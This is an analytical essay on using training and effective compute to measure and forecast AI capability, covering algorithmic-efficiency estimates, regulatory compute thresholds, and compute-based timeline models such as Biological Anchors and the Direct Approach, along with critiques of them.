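Chinchilla outperformed some models trained with more compute. Megatron-Turing NLG, built by Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, which works out to 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. Chinchilla used about a third less but scored higher on three of the four common-sense tests for which Hoffmann and colleagues report scores for both models. A ranking by compute alone would have put Megatron-Turing ahead, though some of Chinchilla's margins were under two points.

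Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5 a few months earlier. Yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. OpenAI has not published the figures, so the compute comparison relies on outside estimates.

Epoch AI's explanation is that developers had learned to train models to reason through problems before answering. Before that, they typically spent about 100 times as much on pre-training as on post-training. The new methods let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now cut pre-training to $20 million and keep post-training at $2 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate that varies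 between benchmarks.

The comparison covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. So the ranking by compute may be right or wrong depending on whether a forecaster counts the experiments. Epoch AI also expected the drop in training compute to be temporary, because OpenAI would return to larger runs once it had learned to scale up post-training.

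Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI had judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a large one, makes training compute even harder to count. The small model gains some of the large model's ability with relatively little compute. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁵ FLOP to train a large model and 10²³ to train a small one on its outputs. The small model's training compute is 10²³ FLOP if we count only its own run, and slightly more than 10²⁵ if we include the large model's. Epoch AI raises the same question about large models that generate training data for smaller ones, but does not answer it.

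These cases refute the claim that more training compute always means a more capable model. More compute may still help when data and methods stay the same, and it may still improve predictions on average. But the exceptions involve the most important models of their time, so a forecaster can't dismiss them as noise.

### Computation spent on the answer

A model's performance also depends on inference compute, the number of operations it performs while answering. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model of GPT-3's size uses about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP to generate 1,000 tokens. If it first generates 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about a hundred times as much, while its training compute stays the same.

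A model can also perform better when it uses more computing power to produce each answer, known as inference compute. An early example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, which played far better when it searched through possible moves than when its neural network simply picked one. Language models can use more inference compute by working through a problem in a longer chain of steps, or by writing many answers and choosing the most common. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues report that accuracy tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of inference compute. Step-by-step reasoning can also make performance improve with model size on tasks where larger models had previously done no better.

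For this reason, a plot of training compute against test scores now mixes two causes. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of capability. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score on it has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Someone who fitted a curve to the non-reasoning models alone would have predicted less than half of the progress. The gain comes partly from new training methods and partly from longer answers, and the index doesn't separate the two effects.

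### Seven systems with both measurements

Even a forecaster who allowed for all this would need a set of leading systems for which both training compute and ability are known. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) looked for such a set among 62 selected systems, using public evidence up to 12 August 2026. It measures ability by the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

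| Systems | Both measurements | Training compute only | Time horizon only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (27) | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Open-weight (35) | 0 | 35 | 0 |

Only seven of the 62 systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon. Every open-weight system (one whose parameters anyone can download) had a compute estimate, but none had a time horizon. Most closed systems, including all those from 2026, had a time horizon but no compute estimate. The gaps therefore depend on what companies choose to disclose, so forecasters can't treat the missing figures as random.

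Newer systems tend to have more compute, better algorithms, better data and longer answers all at once. Costa concludes that a smooth trend across the seven points would therefore not show which of these caused the improvement.

Measurements of ability also depend on the version of the test and how its scores are scaled. METR revised its tests, and Costa compared the old and new results for seven systems. If one system's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was typically about 2.3 times as long on the new one. This estimate is imprecise because it uses so few systems. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% change in scale would take about 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions. Costa also compared six systems' scores on MMLU and a harder successor. A slope of 1 would mean that equal steps on one test match equal steps on the other, but the slope was 0.98 or 1.98 depending on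 how Costa transformed the scores.

The evidence also comes from few sources. Costa counted 71 results and other quantitative findings, of which 52 (73%) came from METR's programme. Those 52 share tasks and methods, and may share errors. Costa chose the systems for the purpose of the study and does not claim to cover them all, so the percentages describe only this sample. Companies have private records that could fill many of the gaps, but people without access to those records have almost no tests of how compute relates to ability among leading systems.

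Some of the compute figures are inferred from performance. When a company publishes too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI may estimate it from the model's benchmark scores, using models whose compute is known. When tested on such models, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI also judged that GPT-4.1 was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP partly because it outperformed GPT-4.5. These estimates are sensible for a database, but using them to show that compute predicts performance would be circular. Epoch AI doesn't estimate the compute of reasoning models this way, because their scores also depend on inference compute.

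Controlled experiments avoid this circularity, but their models are trained with far less compute than the leading systems. The largest Delphi model used 10²³ FLOP. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 5,000 times as much.

### Compute thresholds in law

Legislators use training compute to decide which models need closer scrutiny, which is a less demanding use of the proxy than measuring intelligence. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend such thresholds as a first filter, because regulators can estimate compute before training begins, outsiders can check it, and developers can't easily reduce it without making the model weaker. They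 concede that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, so they want regulators to use evaluations of the model itself to decide which safeguards it needs. The researcher Sara Hooker doubts that compute tracks risk well enough and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that her criticism lacks nuance about the thresholds' purpose. But they recommend counting only pre-training compute, partly because post-training usually added about 1% to the total, and the growth of reasoning training has weakened that argument. A filter can include harmless models, since evaluation will clear them, but it fails if it misses dangerous ones, which more efficient training methods and distillation make more likely.

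## Effective compute and the risk of circular reasoning

The same amount of training compute produces a better model every year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet it scores far higher on MMLU. The improvement came from better algorithms and data, which a FLOP count doesn't measure. To compare old and new models on one axis, forecasters therefore have to adjust compute for these improvements.

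Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual adjustment:

effective compute = efficiency multiplier × training compute

The multiplier is how many times more compute an older reference method needs than the new method to reach a fixed level of performance, such as a test score. Algorithmic progress, in this sense, is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach that level.

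### When effective compute explains nothing

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach 60% on a test, and a new method needs 10²³. The multiplier is ten, so the new model has an effective compute of 10²⁴ FLOP, the same as the old one. It would be circular to explain the equal scores by the equal effective compute, because the forecaster chose a multiplier of ten to match the scores.

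The circular reasoning is harder to spot when a forecaster calculates a separate multiplier for every model. If a model trained with the old method would score 70% with 10²⁵ FLOP and 80% with 10²⁶, then any later model that scores 70% is assigned an effective compute of 10²⁵, and any that scores 80% is assigned 10²⁶, however much compute its developer used. Every model then falls exactly on the old method's curve in a plot of score against effective compute. This fit is not evidence that the measure works, because effective compute has become the test score in different units. Early thermometer makers had the same difficulty because they had no independent temperature reading to check against.

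The idea becomes testable when forecasters measure the multiplier in one case and use it to predict another. In the example, a developer could train a model with the new method, using 10²⁴ FLOP. If the multiplier is still ten, the model's effective compute is 10²⁵ and it should score 70%. The prediction would be wrong if the model scored 65% or 75%.

Forecasters can run this kind of check by measuring a multiplier on one task and using it to predict results on another, by measuring it on small models and predicting the results of large ones, or by fixing its growth rate in advance and predicting the results of models that nobody has trained yet.

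### Measuring the multiplier

The method goes back to Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They counted the operations needed to train newer networks to a fixed level of performance, that of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test images in ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to do as well, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. The most efficient network made 22 times fewer passes through the images and used half as many operations on each pass.

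Even in this simple case, the result depended on incidental choices. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the images. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. A smoother schedule for adjusting the newer networks' parameters often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold, with no meaningful effect on their final accuracy.

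Hernandez and Brown also estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018, by multiplying a 300,000-fold rise in raw compute by a 25-fold gain in efficiency. The efficiency figure came from image classifiers at AlexNet's modest level of accuracy, and the compute figure from the largest training runs of any kind, so the estimate holds only if the efficiency gain carries over to other tasks and much larger scales. They acknowledged that it was unclear how far the trend applied to other tasks, and found faster gains in Go, translation and the video game Dota.

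*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to more than 200 results on two standard collections of text. It found that the compute needed to reach a fixed prediction error had halved every eight to nine months since 2012. But it attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to more compute and 5–40% to better algorithms.

That analysis assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill objected that developers with more compute may also have better methods, which could bias the estimate badly. He said progress might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

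Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided one source of circularity by measuring capability without using compute data. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, and only then compared the scale with training compute. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama models, since models in the same family share training data and methods. On average, ten times the compute raised a model's capability by 0.39 units. Leading models improved by about 0.30 units a year more than their growing compute could explain. Matching that extra improvement with compute alone would take 10^(0.30 ÷ 0.39), or about six times as much compute each year.

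The sixfold estimate depends heavily on the slope within each family, and each family had only four models. The first two Llama families imply yearly gains of about fivefold and fourfold, while Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. Including statistical error, the estimates range from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues had to assume that better methods save the same fraction of compute for small and large models, because they had too little data to check.

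### Whether small-scale gains hold at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption. They trained small LSTMs, a leading design for language models before 2017, and small transformers, the design behind today's language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach one level of prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, so a multiplier measured on the smallest models would badly underestimate the benefit of transformers for large ones.

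Most of the other changes they tested, such as different ways of encoding the position of a word, seemed to save about the same fraction of compute at every scale in the experiments, so multipliers for those changes passed the test over that range. But the savings overlapped. The combined gain of 7.9 was well below the 21.7 that the researchers got by multiplying the separately measured gains. A forecaster who multiplies published gains to estimate effective compute can therefore count the same saving more than once.

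Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the scale of a notable 2023 model, about 10²² FLOP, and accounted for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012. Two scale-dependent changes made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale: the switch to transformers and the better balance between model size and training text that Hoffmann and colleagues found. For a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be as small as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives in ten years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gave a single figure of about 22,000-fold for roughly the same period.

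The 3,360 figure is itself extrapolated from small experiments. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. The experiments show that the multiplier changes with scale within the measured range, but its size at the scale of leading models is much less certain.

If the multiplier depends on scale, its growth rate also depends on the reference method. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger "mixture-of-experts" models, transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token, without changing the design. The multiplier rises by about 63% a year when these models are compared with LSTMs, but stays at two when they are compared with ordinary transformers. The apparent progress in algorithms comes entirely from growth in raw compute, so a forecaster who expected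 the 63% to continue after spending on compute levelled off would be wrong.

### Whether gains on one task hold on another

Some of the gain that researchers attribute to algorithms comes from better training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, calls "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for the progress that remains after accounting for compute. Developers now filter their text heavily, choose it to suit their target tasks, and use models to write more of it. Millidge also saw signs that true algorithmic improvements had begun to contribute more.

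Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the two effects by experiment. They trained small models on different combinations of public text collections and public model recipes (designs and training methods) from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one cut it by a factor of 3.7.

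These two factors don't multiply either. Their product is 44, but when Patel and Han changed the text and the recipe together, the saving was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

The results also depended on the test. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions, medical papers and computer code, did much worse than an older collection of web pages, with a multiplier below one. Patel and Han think this is because the benchmarks mostly concern ordinary web prose. The Pile might well have done better than the older collection on a test of patent law. Patel and Han expect benchmarks for coding or problem-solving to give very different multipliers, so when a gain comes from the choice of data, a figure from one kind of task is a poor guide to another.

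Careful data selection may also matter less at larger scales. Patel and Han suggest, without testing it, that small models benefit most from it because they have little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large model can handle almost any text.

The next table converts these estimates into yearly rates.

| Source | Performance held fixed | Yearly saving in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Accuracy on ImageNet | 1.7-fold |
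| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Prediction error on two text collections | 2.7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Position on a scale built from 38 benchmarks | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prediction error, extrapolated to large models | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Average score on ten easy benchmarks | 1.6-fold |

### Whether a fixed rate predicts later models

A forecaster who fixes the multiplier's growth in advance has to choose a rate. Epoch AI reviewed the published estimates, and its best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Over three years, the low end multiplies effective compute by 8 and the high end by 125,000, before any growth in raw compute. Almost any result would fit that range, so the forecast would be hard to refute.

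A single growth rate for the effective-compute multiplier can be tested against particular models, and it can fail. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5 used about a fifth of the training compute and performed about as well. If the multiplier grows tenfold a year, it grows by only about 20% in a month, so GPT-5 should have had about a quarter of Grok 4's effective compute and performed noticeably worse. The rate may still be a fair average across the industry, but a model's release date doesn't determine how good its developer's methods are.

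Treating the fivefold saving as one month of progress would instead imply a gain of 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, a year. Epoch AI mentions this calculation as an example of how badly estimates go wrong when they rest on a few models.

Distillation also gives multipliers that don't hold at larger scales. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT with 3% of the training compute, a multiplier of about 30. But distillation with all of BERT's training compute wouldn't necessarily match a model trained with 30 times as much, because the small model learns from a teacher and can't gain the missing ability if no better teacher exists. Epoch AI concedes that the definition of effective compute "breaks down somewhat" here.

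### Effective compute in models of the economy

Some economic forecasts treat effective compute as the main cause of progress in AI. *GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, simulates how investment in AI leads to automation and economic growth. It multiplies the physical stock of computing power by a software multiplier, which starts at one and grows with spending on research. Better software improves every existing computer at once, unlike better hardware, which only improves new ones.

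The model then converts effective compute into the share of work tasks that AI can do. Suppose a user assumes that AI can already do 10% of tasks, that the share starts to rise at 10²⁸ effective FLOP, and that it reaches 100% at 10³⁴. A system trained with 10³¹ effective FLOP is halfway between those points on a logarithmic scale, so it can do the first 10% of tasks and half of the remaining 90%, or 55%. Extra computation when the system is used, called inference compute, can raise the share. In one setting that *GATE* describes, 100 times as much inference compute has the same effect as ten times as much training compute.

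Nobody has measured the endpoints, and *GATE* assumes a straight line between them to keep the model simple. It sets even the starting share indirectly, at the value that makes the model's spending on computing match the real economy's. *GATE* therefore shows what would follow if effective compute determined automation, and its output can't be evidence for that assumption.

The paper lists several limits of effective compute. As a single number, it doesn't distinguish an improvement that reduces the compute needed for existing tasks from a breakthrough that makes new tasks possible. It also leaves out data shortages and the fact that some training steps must happen in sequence, however many chips are available.

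In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) distinguishes efficiency from capability. Efficiency is the amount of AI research a unit of compute produces on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Most earlier models combined the two, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

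In Tadepalli's model, AI research can keep speeding itself up indefinitely without new chips or staff only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research, and if only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more tasks, so each gets less. A rise in effective compute that comes entirely from doing old tasks with less compute therefore can't sustain the acceleration. Tadepalli also uses "effective compute" to mean the compute available to run AI researchers multiplied by their efficiency, so figures from this model aren't comparable with adjusted training compute.

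Tadepalli estimates efficiency by averaging four published annual rates. The lowest, 9%, counts only savings that are the same at every scale. The other three are fairly close together: 2.5-fold for image recognition, 2.7-fold for training language models, and 3.2-fold for running models that answer graduate-level science questions. This is some evidence that rates from one task carry over to another, although the estimates cover different years and the last is based on the prices of a small set of models.

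The condition for self-sustaining acceleration held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though he doesn't regard that figure as a probability. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains accounted for 45% of the variation in that result, more than all the other inputs together. Tadepalli concludes that better measurements of efficiency would help most in settling whether the condition holds.

### Turning effective compute into IQ

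A proposal from August 2026 goes further and treats the logarithm of effective compute as an IQ scale. It equates each tenfold increase in effective compute with about 50 IQ points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. At 50 points each, going from an IQ of 100 to 1,000 would take 18 tenfold increases, so the enormous IQs that people sometimes imagine for future AI would be far out of reach.

The argument compares the widths of two S-shaped curves. On a typical AI benchmark, scores rise from 10% to 90% as effective compute grows about tenfold. On a typical IQ test question, the chance of a correct answer rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. If both curves describe the same kind of ability, a tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to about 50 IQ points.

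Critics object that benchmark design produces the S-shaped curve. Nobody releases a test that models already pass, and designers mix easy and hard questions so that the test stays useful for longer. Scores can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so steady improvement at almost any speed traces a rough S.

The objection is strongest against the 50-point figure. Suppose a model's chance of answering any one question rises from 10% to 90% as its effective compute grows about threefold, or half an order of magnitude. If all the questions on a benchmark are equally hard, the total score rises over the same range, and the proposal's method gives 100 IQ points per order of magnitude. If the designer instead spreads the questions evenly over three orders of magnitude in difficulty, the score takes about 2.4 orders of magnitude to rise from 10% to 90%, and the method gives about 20 points for the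 same AI systems. The error comes from comparing a whole benchmark with a single IQ question.

Defenders reply that the logarithm of effective compute is a more natural scale than effective compute itself, because benchmark curves are symmetrical when plotted against the logarithm and lopsided otherwise. That is a fair reason to use the logarithm in graphs. But the curves in the argument are plotted against dates, which are converted to effective compute on the assumption that it grows about tenfold every year. At a constant growth rate, any curve that is symmetrical over time is also symmetrical on the logarithmic scale, so the symmetry provides no separate evidence about effective compute.

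The S-shape is partly a modelling choice too. Psychologists who use this type of IQ test fit an S-curve to each question. Ho and colleagues assume a similar curve when they combine benchmarks, though they note that real scores roughly follow one. IQ also ranks a person relative to other people, with 15 points to a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest IQ among eight billion people would be about 195. No human would score 300, so the meaning of that score would come entirely from the assumed formula.

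Direct tests suggest a much lower rate. On a set of IQ questions kept off the internet, leading models went from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 by the middle of 2026, or roughly 15 points a year. Training compute grows about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI's range for the yearly gain from better methods is twofold to fiftyfold, so effective compute grows between 10- and 250-fold a year. That is 6 to 15 IQ points per factor of ten. Supporters of the higher figure say that models have uneven skills and that their weakest areas hold down the total. If they are right, a single IQ score describes a model poorly. In a fairer test, researchers would estimate each model's effective compute first, then give the same unpublished questions to people and models and compare the curves question by question.

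## Forecasts that express human-level AI as an amount of computation

Forecasters who use effective compute to predict when human-level AI will arrive also need a threshold, the amount of compute that would be enough. The best-known attempt to estimate one is Biological Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough for general intelligence, and made six guesses at the amount.

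### From a brain to a training run

Three of the guesses start from the brain's speed, which Carlsmith had just put at around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The blogger Scott Alexander explains the rest of the calculation in a review that is also called Biological Anchors (Alexander, 2022, *Biological Anchors*):

1. Designed systems are often less efficient than evolved ones, so the model may need ten times the brain's speed, or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.
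2. If each parameter accounts for about ten of those operations, the model has 10¹⁵ parameters, several thousand times as many as GPT-3.
3. Scaling laws then suggest that training takes very roughly H × 10³⁰ FLOP, where H is the "horizon length" in seconds.

The horizon length is how much experience a system needs before it can tell whether a change in its behaviour helped. This takes a second when playing a slot machine but may take ten years when founding a company. Even with a horizon of one second, the model would need about 10¹⁴ seconds of experience, or three million years. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds and named the horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty. She split the range into three anchors.

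The lifetime anchor treats growing up as a training run. A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Cotra thought this estimate was far too low because it implied a substantial chance that a system trained with as much compute as AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, would transform the world, and AlphaStar had not done so. She adjusted the estimate upward, to a median of 10²⁸ operations.

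The evolution anchor estimates the total computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. It assumes a population of about 10²⁰ animals, averaging 10⁵ FLOP/s each, over 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives 10⁴¹ operations. It uses a nematode, a tiny worm, as the average animal because worms vastly outnumber all larger animals. Critics say the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment.

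The genome anchor assumes a model that computes about as fast as the brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Cotra reasoned that evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into brains, a much smaller space than all possible brains. Alexander objects that the Japanese canopy plant has a genome fifty times larger than ours.

| Anchor | Basis | Median compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
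|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-speed model, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-speed model with genome-sized parameter count | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback within 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems in history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

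Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor is too low. The weights are her judgement of how plausible each anchor is. The figures in the table come from Alexander. Epoch AI instead gives 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one, which leaves the total unchanged.

### When someone could pay for it

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more than the world economy produces in a year. Cotra expected three trends to make such a run affordable. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years.

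Together, the trends after 2025 multiply the effective compute of the largest training run by about 2.5 each year. Cotra's model, which includes each anchor's uncertainty, gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. Cotra warned when she released the draft that the numbers were "very much in flux".

Alexander tested the 2052 date by changing the weights and several of the trends at once, and the median moved only to about 2065. This test made the model look more robust than it was, because his changes partly offset each other. He assumed faster algorithmic progress, which brings the date forward, but also lower spending and a slower fall in prices, which push it back.

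### A threshold without a brain

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) objected that Cotra's anchors give estimates of the required computation that span more than 20 orders of magnitude. They added that such models usually predict nothing about weaker systems, so nobody can test them against past AI progress. Their alternative, the Direct Approach, derives this requirement from scaling laws.

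They assume that if experts can't tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model is at least as competent. The reverse doesn't hold, since a program can play superb Go without playing like a person. The compute needed to imitate an expert that well is therefore an upper limit on the compute needed for the skill.

The link to scaling laws comes from statistics. A model's avoidable loss, the L − E of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, is also the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge that a machine wrote the text. A judge who wants to be 90% sure, which means odds of 9 to 1, needs about this much text:

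tokens needed ≈ slowdown × ln(9) ÷ (L − E)

The slowdown is how many times more text a human expert needs than the ideal judge. Nobody had reliable measurements of it, so Epoch AI, which built a forecast on the method, polled its own staff and estimated it at about 53. With the corrected fit for Chinchilla, L − E is 0.16, so an expert should recognize the model's text as machine-written after about 730 tokens, or 550 words.

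Epoch AI's threshold for transformative AI was text that could pass as human-written for between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, a range based on the length of a scientific paper. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 21,000 tokens, which requires an avoidable loss (L − E) of about 0.0055. If ten times the compute removes a third of the avoidable loss, as the corrected fit implies, reaching that level takes about 10³² FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues' original formula gives more than 10³⁴ FLOP, so refitting one curve lowers the estimate more than a hundredfold. Both estimates assume that the curve holds for at least eight orders of magnitude of compute beyond Chinchilla.

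Epoch AI then lowered its thresholds, because the method gives an upper limit on the computation needed. It measured how many orders of magnitude each threshold was from 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the largest training run of the time, and multiplied that distance by 5/7, so a threshold of 10³² FLOP became 10³⁰. Combined with trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, the lowered thresholds gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median of 2029, more than twenty years earlier than Cotra's median.

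Changing the trends doesn't make the forecast match the views of someone who rejects the threshold. When researchers entered the more cautious trends expected by participants in a forecasting tournament, the Direct Approach still predicted transformative AI by 2070. The same participants had put the chance of that below 20%, so they presumably doubted that the amount of computation it calculated would be enough.

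### Yudkowsky's unknown function

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) argues against this step in an imaginary dialogue that begins with Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*. Moravec estimated at the time that the brain performs 10¹³ operations a second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and that strong AI would follow. Supercomputers reached it in 2008 without leading to strong AI.

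Yudkowsky says that the date depends on three things: the computing power available, what people know about cognition and algorithms, and a function that gives the computing power needed at each level of knowledge. In symbols, AI arrives at the first time t when

C(t) ≥ f(K(t))

where C is available compute, K is knowledge and f is the function. Forecasters can plot C. They have no good measure of K, and Yudkowsky thinks they know almost nothing about f. He compares their position with a joke law of his own, that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could work out a date from it without knowing today's minimum.

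Cotra's anchors are estimates of f given what was known in 2020, and her halving time is an estimate of how fast f falls as knowledge grows. Yudkowsky rejects both. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to appear once computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently.

He asks what the halving time implies about the past. If algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, then 2006 methods with 50 times the compute should match any system from 2021. He finds that absurd, since researchers in 2006 could barely train networks with more than a few layers.

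Paul Christiano, who helped Cotra with the report, answered with an experiment in computer chess. A modern program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about 50 times less compute than the winner used, but modern hardware would have cut the cost far more than a thousandfold, so hardware mattered more for reaching the 1995 standard. Christiano agreed, however, that old programs basically can't reach the 2015 standard on any amount of hardware, which makes algorithms more important by that measure. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with language models also suggest that the compute saved by better algorithms depends on the level of performance someone wants. If it does, a single halving time can't describe f.

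In a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph objects to Cotra's estimate that AI methods were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain. Cotra based it partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they are weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020. If the estimate describes the methods of 2000 instead, twenty years of progress at Cotra's rate would make the 2020 threshold about 250 times lower, and a threefold gain every year would make it more than three billion times lower.

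### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had mistaken what the numbers were for. His companion piece, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the specific weaknesses that critics had found and explains why he still values the method. The report describes one expensive way to build transformative AI. By the time anyone can afford it, someone will probably have built transformative AI, either that way or by a cheaper method. The estimate is therefore a soft upper limit on the date.

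This answers the objection that AI won't resemble a brain. Cotra had written that her estimate could still be useful if a very different kind of AI came first. Karnofsky also has a fair answer about the brain's 20 watts. He would take power use seriously as a measure if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if machines were only now approaching the brain's level, and if no better measure were available. Computation meets those conditions much better than power does.

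The reply doesn't supply the missing function. An upper limit on the computation needed holds only if the compute-intensive method works with the stated amount, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He expected the GPT design, scaled up with the training methods of 2021, to stall not far beyond GPT-3. Later models went much further, but developers also changed the training methods, so nobody has tested his exact prediction.

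Karnofsky's defence also doesn't fully cover the report's main forecast. Cotra thought her model would overstate the chance of transformative AI in the next few years and understate it in the long run, and she treated the result as a central estimate. Transformative AI arriving early would be consistent with an upper limit, but it would count against a distribution that gave it only a 10% chance of arriving by 2031.

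### The 2026 retrospective

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) asks why a model with such good premises gave a date that he now considers about twenty years too late. He relies on a 2025 report card in which John Crox compared the model's 2023 successor with Epoch AI's data. Tom Davidson built that successor, adding the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), both Davidson's model and Epoch AI's *GATE* set the compute threshold by Cotra's method, so they would share any error in that method.

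Alexander reports that effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold. The 10.7-fold figure combines a 3.6-fold rise in physical compute with a 3.0-fold gain from algorithms. The forecasters had expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year. Cotra had taken her rate mainly from Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, then lowered it because she thought progress was easier on a narrow problem with a clear benchmark. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. The blogger nostalgebraist cited this admission as a reason for distrust years before the error was found.

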